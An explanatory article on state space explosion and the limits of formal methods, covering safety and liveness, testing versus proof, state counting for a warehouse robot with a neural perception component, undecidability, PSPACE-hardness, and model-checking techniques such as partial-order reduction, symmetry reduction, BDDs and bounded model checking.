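# State space explosion in AI-enabled software and the limits of formal methods

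## States, properties and the ways of checking them

State space explosion is the rapid growth in the number of distinct conditions, or states, a program can be in as it gains processes, variables and inputs. The growth is typically exponential because each new part multiplies the count. The most direct way to be certain about a program is to examine every state it can reach, but no computer can do this for all but small programs. Formal methods are mathematically based techniques for deciding whether a system, or a model of it, meets a precise statement of what it should do. State space explosion is the main limit on those that work by search.

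AI-enabled software has at least one component, such as a neural network, that was trained on data rather than written by a programmer. Such a component usually accepts a vast range of inputs, and usually nobody has written down which outputs would be correct. Both facts matter to anyone who has to verify such a system or judge someone else's claim to have verified one. The ideas they need are older than AI-enabled software, and a program with two processes and a buffer is enough to explain most of them.

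### States and transitions

The state of a system at a given moment consists of the values of its variables, the position of each process in its code, and any messages sent but not yet received. A process is one thread of instructions that runs alongside others. A transition is a single step from one state to the next. A state is reachable if some series of transitions leads to it from an allowed starting state.

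*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) begins with a small program in which a producer process puts messages into a buffer and a consumer process takes them out. The buffer can hold *b* messages. The producer adds one to a counter *s* after putting in each message, and the consumer adds one to a counter *r* after taking each message out. Both counters return to zero on reaching a constant *k*, which must be larger than *b*. Before putting in a message, the producer computes *s* − *r* modulo *k* and waits if the result is *b*, since the buffer is full. The consumer waits if the result is 0.

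When *b* = 2 and *k* = 3, each counter holds 0, 1 or 2, and the buffer holds 0, 1 or 2 messages. Each of the two processes is always at one of three points in its code (testing the counters, moving a message, or updating its own counter). This gives 3⁵ = 243 conceivable states, of which only 45 are reachable. The other 198 combine values that cannot occur together, such as both counters at 0, both processes at their tests and two messages in the buffer. A fault that could occur only in an unreachable state would do no harm, so much of verification consists of finding out which states a program can reach.

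The program does not determine which process takes the next step. Two processes that take ten steps each, without waiting, can interleave in 184,756 orders. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, recalls learning in the early 1970s that this made concurrent algorithms hard to get right. The buffer program has infinitely many possible runs because it never stops, but every run moves among the same 45 states.

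### Safety and liveness

A specification states precisely the properties a system must have. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which the last state repeats forever if the program stops. It defines a property as a set of acceptable sequences, and a program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set.

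Lamport (1977) divided the properties worth proving into safety properties, which rule something out, and liveness properties, which require something to occur. Owicki and Lamport (1982) gave the familiar wording that safety means "something bad never happens" and liveness means "something good eventually does happen". For the buffer, the safety property is that the producer never puts a message into a full buffer and the consumer never takes one from an empty buffer. A liveness property would be that every message put in eventually comes out.

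Safety and liveness properties differ formally in what it takes to show a violation. If an execution violates a safety property *P*, it has a finite prefix α such that αβ lies outside *P* for every possible continuation β. If *P* is a liveness property, every finite prefix α has some continuation β such that αβ lies in *P*. A finite log can therefore prove that a run violated a safety property, but not that it violated a liveness property. Replacing "the message eventually arrives" with "the message arrives within half a second" turns a liveness property into a safety property, because an observer can see the failure once half a second has passed without the message arriving.

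Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Total correctness, for instance, combines the safety property that the program never stops with a wrong answer and the liveness property that it eventually stops. One proves safety by finding an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, and typically proves liveness by finding a quantity that shrinks as the program runs but cannot shrink forever.

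A specification generally needs both safety and liveness properties, because a producer and consumer that never do anything still satisfy the buffer's safety property.

### Testing, searching and proving

Suppose a programmer sets *k* = 2 for a buffer that holds two messages, breaking the rule that *k* must exceed *b*. A full buffer now gives *s* − *r* = 0 modulo 2, as an empty one does, so the producer never waits.

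If the consumer keeps pace when a tester runs this program, the buffer never holds more than one message and the run looks correct, as would a million more like it. The fault appears only if the producer gets far enough ahead, which depends on the machine's scheduling.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) used a hardware example to show why exhaustive testing is impractical. A computer at his university had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying all 2⁵⁴ of them would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but it had to be able to get any of them right because nobody could know in advance which would be needed. Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He added that the problem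 is worse for large programs. If each of *N* components is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly *p* to the power *N*. For a hundred components at 99 per cent each, that is about 37 per cent.

Testing can sometimes show that a program has no bugs, so Dijkstra's remark that it can't is too strong if taken literally. Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, points out that if a function has few enough inputs, one can try them all, and that if a proof shows that every input in a group behaves alike, testing one from each group is enough. This is close to Dijkstra's own view. He objected to treating the mechanism as a black box and recommended using what one knows of its inner structure.

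Model checking uses that structure to search all reachable states of a model automatically. The checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible next step, records the states it has visited, and stops when it finds no new ones. On the correct buffer program it stops after 45 states, and since no run can leave those 45, the safety property holds for runs of any length. On the version with *k* = 2, the search finds a state where the producer is about to put a third message into a full buffer. The path there takes seven steps, all by the producer: two full rounds of test, put and update, then one more test. Such a path is a counterexample, a concrete run or input that violates the property. In *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, Clarke remarks that some people use model checkers for the counterexamples alone.

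A proof can check a property without listing states. Lamport's proof for the buffer covers every capacity *b* and every *k* larger than *b* at once, whereas a search would have to be repeated for each pair of values. The proof relies mainly on the fact that adding one to *s* raises *s* − *r* modulo *k* by exactly one, provided that the difference was below *k* − 1. The producer's test guarantees a difference below *b*, and *b* is at most *k* − 1, so this condition holds. If *k* = *b*, the difference can be *k* − 1 and the addition takes it to zero, so the proof fails at the same step as the program. Because the processes run concurrently, Lamport must also show that no step of either process falsifies what the proof assumes about the other.

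Proving programs correct is laborious. Clarke and colleagues describe the handwritten program proofs of the 1960s and 1970s as tedious and dependent on ingenuity, with long proofs for short programs. Proof assistants now check every step mechanically, but a person or a program still has to find the steps.

### What a verifier can get wrong

A verifier is sound if everything it declares correct is correct. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property in its class. For the buffer program, a tool that examines only the run in which the two processes strictly take turns is unsound. It would pass the faulty version with *k* = 2, because the buffer never fills in that run. A tool that ignores the counters and tracks only the number of messages and the positions of the processes cannot rule out that the producer goes ahead when the buffer is full, so it rejects both the faulty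 version and the correct one. This tool is sound, because its only errors are false alarms, but it is incomplete, because it cannot prove the correct version correct. The full search through 45 states is both sound and complete for this program.

Wayne reports a false alarm from Dafny, a verifier for programs that carry their specifications as annotations. His function returns the element before a given value *x* in a list. Dafny first found a true fault, which is that nothing comes before *x* if it is the first element. He changed the function to return the last element in that case, and Dafny then reported that the list might be empty. It cannot be empty at that point, because the function has just found *x* in it, but Dafny could not infer this without a hint. Wayne later noticed that his specification was wrong, because it rejects the program's correct answer for the list *a*, *r*, *x*,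 *r*. He concludes that a proof establishes conformance to a specification, which is less than correctness.

Donaldson (2026) notes that most interesting verification problems are undecidable for software with unbounded state, such as integers of any size or memory that grows on demand. For these problems, no tool can be sound, avoid all false alarms and always finish. Restricting the system to finitely many states removes this obstacle but leads to state space explosion. Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, then turned to randomised testing because it found real bugs in projects with millions of lines of code, though he concedes that such testing guarantees nothing. Wayne says many engineers make the same choice for a practical reason, which is that a little testing may find a real bug, whereas a little proving seldom yields much.

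### A component without line-by-line intent

Everything so far assumes that somebody can say what the program is for. Each line of the buffer program has a purpose that a reviewer can check it against, but a trained component has no such lines.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a neural network, in its standard form, as a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer computes each output by multiplying every input by a weight, adding up the products and a constant called the bias, and applying an activation function to the sum. A common activation function, ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves other values unchanged. A layer that uses ReLU therefore computes *y* = ReLU(*Wx* + *c*), where the matrix *W* contains the weights and *c* contains the biases. The output of each layer is the input of the next, and the last layer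 often omits the ReLU. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples.

Bollig sets two tiny networks side by side. Both have two inputs, three ReLU units in the middle and one output. One of them computes

ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂) − ReLU(−*x*₂).

The last two terms together equal *x*₂, so the output is the larger of the two inputs. For 3 and 2, it is 1 + 2 − 0 = 3. The other network has the same shape, but its weights are numbers like 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and its purpose is much harder to work out from them. It gives 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93).

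This network outputs 96.55 for (93, 4) and 0.07 for (−5, −5), although a tester who stopped at the earlier inputs would guess that it, too, computes the maximum with a small error. Nobody can say whether either output is a fault, because there is no stated intention to compare it with.

The problem is greater in practice, because people train networks for exactly the tasks they cannot define. Bollig gives the example of an image classifier for animals. It is correct if it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but using that as a specification would require a mathematical definition of which arrays of pixels show a dog, and anyone who could write one would probably not need the network. Formal methods can still be applied, because a network follows a precise sequence of arithmetic steps and some desirable properties can be stated exactly, though none of these amounts to recognising dogs. One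 such property is robustness, which requires that small changes to an image do not entirely change its classification.

### The warehouse robot

Neural networks mostly run inside larger systems, alongside ordinary code. The running example here is a robot that carries goods around a warehouse. Its software has four processes: perception interprets the camera image, planning chooses a route, motor control sets the speed and steering, and communication exchanges messages with the warehouse's central computer. Each process has 50 local states, where a local state is a position in the code together with the values of the process's private variables. The processes share eight on/off mode flags (for "carrying a load", "battery low" and the like) and a 32-bit counter that numbers the control cycles. The camera produces greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 possible grey levels per pixel,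 and perception feeds the 4,096 pixel values to a neural network that reports whether a person is near. Even without the camera, the robot's software has far more possible states than the buffer, which has 243.

The robot's safety property is that it never exceeds walking speed when a person is less than two metres away. If *v* is the robot's speed, *w* is walking speed and *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest person, no reachable state may have both *d* < 2 and *v* > *w*. A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies this property, so a usable specification would add a liveness property, such as that the robot eventually completes every delivery it accepts.

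The symbol *d* is harder to handle than speed. Speed is a variable in the program, or close to one, but the distance to a person is a fact about the warehouse, and the software has only pixel values and the network's report on them. An engineer can state exactly, and check with ordinary methods, that motor control keeps to walking speed whenever the network has reported a person nearby. It is much harder to state that the network reports a person whenever one stands within two metres, because that again requires a definition of which images show a person. Even a network that never missed anybody would not be enough on its own. If planning is slow to pass the report on, motor control may still be acting on an older report from when the aisle was empty.

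## Estimating how many states a system can reach

The number of states the robot's software can reach is the first thing that determines whether a model checker could search them all. Finding the exact number requires running the search, but a few multiplications give an upper bound and show which parts of the design account for most of it.

### Multiplying the parts

If one part of a system has 10 possible conditions and another has 20, the two together have at most 200. By the same rule, a memory of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible contents. *State explosion* (Tripakis, 2019) gives three examples. A circuit with ten flip-flops, each of which stores one bit, has 1,024 states, which a modern model checker can handle easily. An array of ten 32-bit integers has 2³²⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶. The fastest cache of a single processor core has roughly 2⁵¹²⁰⁰⁰.

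The robot has four processes with 50 local states each, which gives 50⁴ = 6.25 million combinations. The eight mode flags multiply that number by 2⁸ = 256, and the 32-bit cycle counter multiplies the result by about 4.3 billion. The table shows how long a checker would take to cover these states at a million states a second.

| Parts included | States | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Four processes | 6.25 million | 6 seconds |
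| and eight flags | 1.6 billion | 27 minutes |
| and the 32-bit counter | 6.9 × 10¹⁸ | 218,000 years |
| and one camera frame | about 10⁹⁸⁸³ | over 10⁹⁸⁶⁹ years |

Memory is also a limit, because a checker normally records the states it has visited. Without the counter, a robot state fits in 32 bits (six for each process and eight for the flags), so all 1.6 billion states take 6.4 gigabytes. Adding the counter increases each state to 64 bits and the full record to about 55 billion gigabytes.

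These figures leave out messages in transit, which are part of the state but easy to forget. A channel that holds up to four messages of ten kinds can be empty or contain any sequence of one to four messages, which gives 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 conditions. Adding one such channel to the processes and flags would increase the time from 27 minutes to about 206 days.

The number of possible camera frames is far larger. Each frame has 4,096 pixels with 256 grey levels each, so there are 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ = 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible frames, or about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴. A computer a billion times faster would reduce the exponent of the search time by only nine.

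Counting ranges of input values instead of individual values does not help much. Some verifiers for neural network controllers divide the range of each input into cells and check one cell at a time, which works for a few inputs such as speed and position. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) rules this out for images because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Even with two cells per pixel, dark and light, the robot's camera would need 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ cells, about 10¹²³³. The paper adds that it is harder to specify which images to cover. An engineer can easily state the range of speeds the robot will encounter, but nearly all of the 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible frames are visual noise, and there is no simple description of the frames a warehouse camera might produce.

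### Orderings are not states

The number of orders in which processes can take their steps is a separate quantity, and usually a much larger one. Suppose *n* processes take *k* steps each. There are (*nk*)! ways to arrange all the steps in a row, but the steps of any one process must stay in their own order, so one divides by *k*! for each process. That leaves

(*nk*)! / (*k*!)ⁿ

interleavings. For four processes of five steps, this is 20!/(5!)⁴, or about 11.7 billion.

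Each of those processes is always at one of six positions, from "not started" to "finished", so all 11.7 billion interleavings share the same 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations of positions. The number of states can be higher if the steps change shared variables, since different orders may leave different values behind, but it is often still tiny compared with the number of interleavings. A checker that recognises states it has already visited need not explore onwards from them again, so its workload depends on the number of states, whereas the workload of a tool that simply runs the program repeatedly under different schedules depends on the number of interleavings.

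*Iterative Context Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs*, by Musuvathi and Qadeer, points out that the number of steps contributes more to the explosion than the number of threads, because most programs have few threads but each thread performs many steps. Four threads of 100 steps each have about 10²³⁷ interleavings. The paper therefore limits the number of preemptions, which are interruptions of a thread that could have continued. For *n* threads of *k* steps each that never wait for each other, the number of runs with *c* preemptions is at most the number of ways to choose *c* of the *nk* steps, times (*n* + *c*)!. With four threads of 100 steps and two preemptions, this bound is 79,800 × 720, or about 57 million.

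Their measurements also show that many orderings lead to the same states. In one test program, a queue that two threads access at once, some runs have at least 35 preemptions, but the runs with at most 11 covered every reachable state.

### Paths through code

A program with a single process has only one ordering, but it can have an enormous number of paths. A path is the sequence of instructions that one run follows. Each `if` statement can double the number of paths, so 30 of them in a row allow up to 2³⁰, about a billion. An `if` inside a loop can double the number again on every iteration. A few lines of code that count the bright pixels among the robot's 4,096 have 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ paths, and a loop with no fixed limit can have infinitely many. This growth is called path explosion, and it limits any tool that analyses a program one path at a time.

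As with orderings, many paths can lead to the same state. If the pixels arrive one by one and the program does not keep them, its state consists of the number of pixels read and how many of those were bright. There are about 8.4 million such pairs. Some paths are also impossible. Two successive tests of the "battery low" flag have four combinations of outcomes, but only two can occur if nothing changes the flag between the tests.

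A language-model agent that chooses a software tool at each step has similar paths. With 20 possible actions and 30 steps, there are 20³⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁹. This is a low estimate for a real agent, since an action such as writing a file also involves a choice of text, and the tools can return different results. Merging states helps less here than it did with the four processes, because such an agent usually keeps a record of its actions and bases its next choice on that record. Two different sequences of actions therefore leave it in different states.

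The same growth affects attempts to repair an agent's mistakes. *Managing the Stochastic* (2025) considers workflows in which a language model carries out each step of a programming task and a check accepts or rejects the result. If an earlier step picked the wrong file, retrying a failed patch is useless. Trying every combination of *R* attempts at each of *K* steps takes on the order of *R*ᴷ trials, or about 2 × 10¹⁴ for three attempts at each of 30 steps. The paper instead proposes fixed limits on attempts. The system first retries the failed step, then returns to an earlier step that a person has designated in advance, and finally hands the problem to a person. This limits computation by leaving most combinations untried.

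### Why the product is an upper bound

Multiplying the number of values each part can take overestimates the number of reachable states unless the parts vary independently, which they rarely do. The buffer program with capacity 2 can reach only 45 of its 243 conceivable states, and the proportion is smaller for larger buffers. With a capacity of 100 and counters that return to zero at 101, only 90,597 of the 9,272,709 conceivable states are reachable, which is less than 1 per cent. Almost all of the difference arises because the number of messages in the buffer was counted as a separate factor, even though the two counters and the positions of the processes determine it completely.

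Small instances can reveal this kind of dependence. For buffers of capacity 1, 2 and 3, with counters as small as the rules allow, the products are 72, 243 and 576, while exhaustive search finds 12, 45 and 96 reachable states. The products grow with the cube of the capacity, while the reachable states grow roughly with its square. Extrapolating from such a series gives a better estimate than the product does, but the estimate is not a guaranteed bound.

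The robot's counter should be examined in the same way, because it raises the search time from 27 minutes to 218,000 years. If the robot runs 100 control cycles a second, the counter takes 497 days to go through all its values. If the robot restarts every night, the counter never gets past 8.64 million, which cuts the search to about 440 years. If the counter only labels log entries, no decision depends on it, and the engineer can leave it out of the model, which brings the search back to 27 minutes. If planning uses the counter to judge how old a network report is, leaving it out would be a mistake, but the engineer might be able to replace it with the report's age, which has far fewer relevant values.

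The product is also a bound only for the parts of the system that the model includes. An estimate that omits the message channel can be too low by a factor of thousands, even though its arithmetic is correct.

### Large but easy, small but hard

A large number of states does not by itself make verification impossible. *Imandra CodeLogician* (2026), which describes a tool for analysing program logic, includes a function that calculates discounts. Premium customers get a discount of 20 on orders above 100 and 10 on other orders, while standard customers get 10 on orders above 100 and 0 on others. An order can be any whole number, so there are infinitely many inputs. They fall into four regions, each with a constant discount, so checking four cases is enough to verify the function completely.

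Regularity can make a large set of states manageable in the same way. A panel of 67 independent switches has about 1.5 × 10²⁰ states, but one short sentence describes them all: each switch may be on or off, whatever the others are. This is why model checkers that store descriptions of sets instead of individual states have handled some systems with 10²⁰ states.

A short program can be hard to verify if its behaviour has no such pattern. Suppose a program reads two whole numbers greater than 1, multiplies them and raises an alarm if the product equals a particular 600-digit constant. A counterexample to the claim that the alarm never sounds would be two factors of that constant. Much of public-key cryptography relies on the difficulty of finding such factors.

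Regions of equal behaviour can matter more than raw states, so a way to estimate their number by reading the code would be useful. Language models did this badly in a test that *Imandra CodeLogician* reports. The test used 50 programs modelled on real systems, such as a smart warehouse controller. An exact estimate scored 1, an estimate off by one scored 0.5, and an estimate off by three scored 0.33. The average score was 0.186, about what an estimate off by 20 would receive. The result comes from the tool's own developers, who took the tool's count as the right answer, so it is better evidence of the difficulty of counting regions by reading code than of the product's merits.

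### What no program can decide

According to Donaldson, most interesting verification problems for software with unbounded state are undecidable because of the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case.

Suppose a program *H* could always determine correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. One could then write a program *D* that takes the text of any program and uses *H* to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. *D* loops forever if *H* returns yes and stops if *H* returns no. When *D* runs on its own text, *H*'s answer about *D* is therefore wrong either way, so *H* cannot exist.

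The same problem applies to safety properties. For any program *P* that has nothing to do with motors, one can build a controller that runs *P* and, if *P* stops, orders full speed. A tool that could always decide whether a controller ever orders full speed could also decide whether any given *P* stops, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, generalises this to every property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Under that condition, some program *Q* must differ from a program that never produces an answer in whether it has the property. A combined program can run *P* first and then behave like *Q*. It never answers if *P* never stops, and it computes whatever *Q* computes if *P* stops. Deciding whether the combined program has the property would therefore settle whether *P* stops. The theorem does not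 apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a hundred lines.

A program's memory can be unlimited even if each of its variables is limited. When a procedure calls itself, the program has to store where to return after each call, and the list of return points can grow forever. *CUBA* (Liu and Wahl, 2018) cites a result by Ramalingam which implies that reachability is undecidable for concurrent threads that run such procedures. A common response is to limit the number of switches between threads. This makes the method incomplete, but it is generally thought to still catch most bugs.

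A physical computer has finite memory, so in principle one could run a deterministic program until it stopped or repeated a state. With one gigabyte of memory, however, the first repetition might take about 2 to the power of 8 billion steps.

### The cost of deciding finite systems

The robot has 64 bits, so its number of states is finite. Finite systems are still difficult because a short description can represent a vast number of states. Complexity theory measures the computing resources needed to solve a problem relative to the length of that description.

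The relevant class is PSPACE, the set of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in that class. Nobody has proved that such problems require exponential time, but most computer scientists believe they have no polynomial-time solution.

In *Decidability and complexity of Petri net problems*, Esparza uses Petri nets, a simple model of concurrent systems, to explain why reachability is PSPACE-hard. A Petri net consists of places, which can hold tokens, and transitions, which take tokens from some places and put tokens on others. In the nets he considers, no place ever holds more than one token, so a net with *n* places has 2ⁿ possible states, like a system with *n* on/off variables.

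The proof shows that such a net can simulate a computer with limited memory. The computer has a row of memory cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a table of rules that determines its next move from its internal state and the symbol under the head. The net has one place for each internal state, one for each position of the head, and one for each pairing of a cell with a symbol. A token on a place means that the corresponding statement is true, for example "cell 7 contains a 1". Each possible move is a transition that removes the three tokens for the old internal state, head position and symbol, and adds three for the new ones.

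A machine with 10 internal states, 20 cells and 3 symbols becomes a net with 10 + 20 + 60 = 90 places, although the machine has about 700 billion configurations. The net makes exactly the same moves as the machine. A fast method for deciding reachability in nets would therefore also decide whether any such machine ever reaches a given configuration, a problem known to be PSPACE-hard. Esparza lists 14 common questions about nets, such as whether the system can get stuck, and reports that all are PSPACE-hard.

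He also shows, using a construction by Savitch, that nearly all of these questions need no more than polynomial memory. To find out whether the robot can get from state *A* to state *B* within 2⁶⁴ steps, the procedure would try every halfway state *M* and check whether *M* is reachable from *A*, and *B* from *M*, within 2⁶³ steps each. It would check each half the same way, halving again until only single steps remain. Because it reuses its memory for each new *M*, it stores only one 64-bit halfway state at each of 64 levels, roughly 500 bytes in all. An ordinary search would fill 55 billion gigabytes but finish vastly sooner, because the halving method keeps repeating the same work.

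### What worst cases imply for a given program

These theorems apply to whole classes of programs. A vendor who claims to decide every program in an undecidable class is wrong, but undecidability does not rule out a proof about a particular program. Tools that can return "unknown" prove that many real programs terminate, including moderately sized Windows device drivers.

PSPACE-hardness likewise describes how the required computation grows in the worst case as descriptions get longer. It doesn't determine whether the robot's processes and flags take 27 minutes, because that is a fixed system with a known bound. The growth also depends on which part of the system gets larger. Malkis, in *Reachability in Multithreaded Programs Is Polynomial in the Number of Threads*, argues that the computation needed to decide reachability need not grow exponentially with the number of threads, even though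 the number of states does. Unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved in polynomial time, a result like this can hold only if something else is bounded, such as the size of the memory that the threads share.

Esparza considers the old division into tractable and intractable problems too coarse. Model checkers have verified many interesting systems even though the problems they solve are PSPACE-complete, and commercial solvers routinely handle large instances of problems that are exponential in the worst case. Hardness results are more useful as a warning against shortcuts that supposedly work for every system. Esparza once came across a paper that reduced reachability in these nets to three conditions that were comparatively easy to check. If this were correct, reachability would be in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly.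 NP would then equal PSPACE, which hardly anybody believes, so Esparza concluded that the claim was almost certainly false, although he had no counterexample. Stephan Melzer later found one with five places and three transitions, which has at most 32 states.

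## Searching a large state space with model checking

A model checker can search the robot's software in 27 minutes if the model leaves out the cycle counter, but adding one message channel raises the time to 206 days. Some techniques reduce the work by skipping states or handling many at once, while others search a shorter or simpler version of the system. Each relies on a particular kind of structure, so a technique that works well for one system may not help with another.

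### Explicit search

The search of the buffer program's 45 states was explicit, meaning that the checker stores each visited state individually in a table. It also keeps a queue of states whose successors it has yet to explore, and it stops when the queue is empty. If it explores states in the order it found them, the first counterexample it finds is the shortest possible, like the seven-step path in the faulty buffer program.

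Only an infinite run can violate a liveness property, so the checker cannot find a violation by looking at individual states. In a finite system, an infinite run must return to a state it has already been in, so the checker looks for a reachable cycle on which the required event never happens. It finds one even in the correct buffer program, where the producer can fill the buffer and then test the counters forever while the consumer never gets a turn. A reasonable scheduler would not allow this, so the engineer adds a fairness assumption that every process keeps getting turns. The checker then ignores cycles that violate this assumption.

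Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis report in their *Turing Lecture* that checking a property written in CTL, a common language for stating such properties, takes time proportional to the size of the state graph multiplied by the length of the property. Properties are usually short, so the number of states matters most. At the time, they considered explicit search adequate for systems with about a million states, and larger memories have since raised that figure. In *Symbolic Model Checking*, Burch, Clarke, McMillan and colleagues (1992) identified the table of states as the usual bottleneck for realistic systems.

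A checker can shrink the table by storing a short fingerprint of each state instead of the full state, which may take up hundreds of bytes if it includes message queues. If two states have the same fingerprint, the checker treats the second as already visited and does not explore from it, so it could miss a violation. With a billion states and random 64-bit fingerprints, the chance that at least two states share a fingerprint is about 2.7 per cent.

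### Partial-order reduction

Suppose ten processes each take a single step, which sets a private flag. The system has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and the steps can occur in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, all of which end in the same state. If the engineer only wants to know whether that final state is correct, the checker can follow one order and visit 11 states.

Partial-order reduction finds such savings automatically. Two steps are independent if neither can prevent the other and both orders lead to the same state. In each state, the checker explores only some of the possible steps and postpones the others. It must choose the steps to explore so that nothing the other processes could do in the meantime would interfere with them. It must also not postpone a step forever by going round a cycle. Emerson and colleagues list several published rules for making this choice, which differ in detail but share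 many ideas. SPIN, a model checker for concurrent software, uses one of these rules.

The choice of which orders to try also depends on the property. If the property is that process 7 never finishes before process 3, running the processes in numerical order satisfies it, but many other orders violate it. The checker must therefore treat the final steps of these two processes as dependent and try them in both orders.

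The savings shrink when processes interact. Suppose the ten processes form five pairs, and the two processes in each pair write different values to a shared variable. The final value depends on which process wrote last, so the checker has to try both orders within each pair. It can still deal with the pairs one after another, which reduces the number of states from 3,125 to 125. With ten pairs, the number falls from about 9.8 million to 4,093, but the reduced number still roughly doubles with each additional pair. According to Donaldson, the reduced state space of a concurrent system typically remains exponential in the number of components.

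A checker may also fail to detect that steps are independent. Writes to elements *i* and *j* of an array are independent if *i* and *j* differ, but a checker that cannot determine whether they differ has to explore both orders.

### Symmetry reduction

If several processes are identical, it often does not matter which of them is in which state. Suppose a warehouse has ten identical robots, each with 50 possible states, and any robot can send messages to any other. A system state in which robot 1 is loading and robot 2 is charging is equivalent to one in which those two robots have swapped states. The checker can sort the ten robots' states before looking up the combination in its table, so all rearrangements share one entry.

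Treating the ten robots as interchangeable reduces 50¹⁰, or about 9.8 × 10¹⁶, combinations to about 6.3 × 10¹⁰, a factor of about 1.6 million. The greatest possible factor is 10!, or about 3.6 million, the number of ways to rearrange ten robots. The actual saving is smaller because swapping two robots in the same state changes nothing.

If each robot can send messages only to the next one in a ring, swapping two robots changes who receives whose messages. Rotating the whole ring preserves this pattern, but there are only ten rotations, so the saving is at most a factor of ten. Donaldson likewise contrasts the factorial saving in a fully connected network with the linear saving in a ring to show how much the technique depends on the system. The technique gives no saving for the four processes inside a single robot, because they are all different. A property that refers to one particular robot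 also reduces the saving, because only the other nine remain interchangeable.

According to Emerson and colleagues, when a system is made of similar processes, engineers can in many cases verify its design for any number of processes by model checking it at one fixed size.

### Symbolic search

A symbolic model checker stores a set of states as a formula that is true for exactly those states, instead of listing them. The formula can be short even if the set is very large. For the panel of 67 independent switches, the formula is "true".

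The search starts with one formula for the initial states and another that relates the variables' values before a step to their values after it. The checker combines the two to get a formula for all states reachable in one step. It adds these states to the set of states found so far and repeats until the set stops growing.

The checker needs a compact way to store formulas and a fast way to check whether two are equivalent. A binary decision diagram (BDD) provides both. It is like a flowchart that tests one on/off variable at a time, always in the same order, and ends in "true" or "false". The software merges identical parts of the flowchart and removes tests that make no difference. Equivalent formulas then have identical diagrams, so the checker can easily detect when the set has stopped growing.

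In 1987, McMillan, then a graduate student, thought of using binary decision diagrams (BDDs) for model checking. Burch and colleagues used them to verify examples with more than 10²⁰ states, and later refinements raised the figure above 10¹²⁰.

The size of a BDD can depend heavily on the order of its variables. Suppose a model has to represent the condition that two *n*-bit numbers *a* and *b* are equal, for instance to check that one process has received as many messages as another has sent. If the diagram tests *a*₁, *b*₁, *a*₂, *b*₂ and so on, it compares the numbers one bit at a time. It needs one node for each bit of *a*, two for each bit of *b* (one for each value of the matching bit of *a*) and two end nodes, or 3*n* + 2 in total. If the diagram instead tests all of *a* before any of *b*, it needs a separate path for each of the 2ⁿ values of *a*, and the total is 3 · 2ⁿ − 1 nodes.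 For 32-bit numbers, the first order gives 98 nodes and the second gives about 12.9 billion.

Finding a good variable order is difficult, and sometimes none exists. Emerson and colleagues give the example of a circuit that multiplies two *n*-bit numbers, where the BDD for the middle bit of the result grows exponentially with *n* whatever the order. Replacing BDDs with another data structure would not solve the problem in general. *The size of BDDs and other data structures* proves that no data structure of polynomial size can represent the set of initial states that satisfy a property for every model and every property, if the structure also allows a quick check of whether a state is in the set.

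Symbolic search can be slow even when its diagrams are small. The robot's 32-bit counter reaches only one new value per control cycle, so a simple symbolic search would need at least 4.3 billion rounds to cover all the counter's values.

### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking looks only for violations within a fixed number of steps, *k*. Let *I*(*s*) mean that *s* is an initial state, *R*(*s*, *t*) that the system can go from *s* to *t* in one step, and *P*(*s*) that *s* satisfies the safety property. A run of *k* steps that violates the property exists if some states *s*₀ to *s*ₖ make this formula true:

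*I*(*s*₀) ∧ *R*(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ *R*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ (¬*P*(*s*₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬*P*(*s*ₖ))

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". The checker writes each state as a row of on/off variables and passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make it true. Any values the solver finds describe a counterexample step by step. If the solver proves that none exist, the checker can increase *k* and try again.

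For the faulty buffer program, the formula has no solution for any *k* up to 6, and at *k* = 7 the solver finds the path to the full buffer. The method also works on much larger systems. Emerson and colleagues describe a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory elements and 9,499 inputs, for which the formula had about 4 million variables. The solver took 69 seconds to find the shortest violation, which was 37 steps long. Emerson and colleagues considered bounded model checking with SAT solvers probably the most widely used form of model checking at the time.

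An engineer who stopped at *k* = 6 would have received a clean result for a program that fails at the next step. The formula for *k* steps does not describe step *k* + 1, so its lack of a solution does not rule out a failure there. A clean result becomes a proof if *k* is large enough to reach every reachable state. The correct buffer program has 45 reachable states, and a shortest path never visits a state twice, so *k* = 44 is sufficient. In general, a *k* equal to the diameter, the length of the longest shortest path between any two states, is enough. The diameter is hard to compute for a large system and can be huge. A 32-bit counter that increases by one at each step has a diameter of about 4.3 billion.

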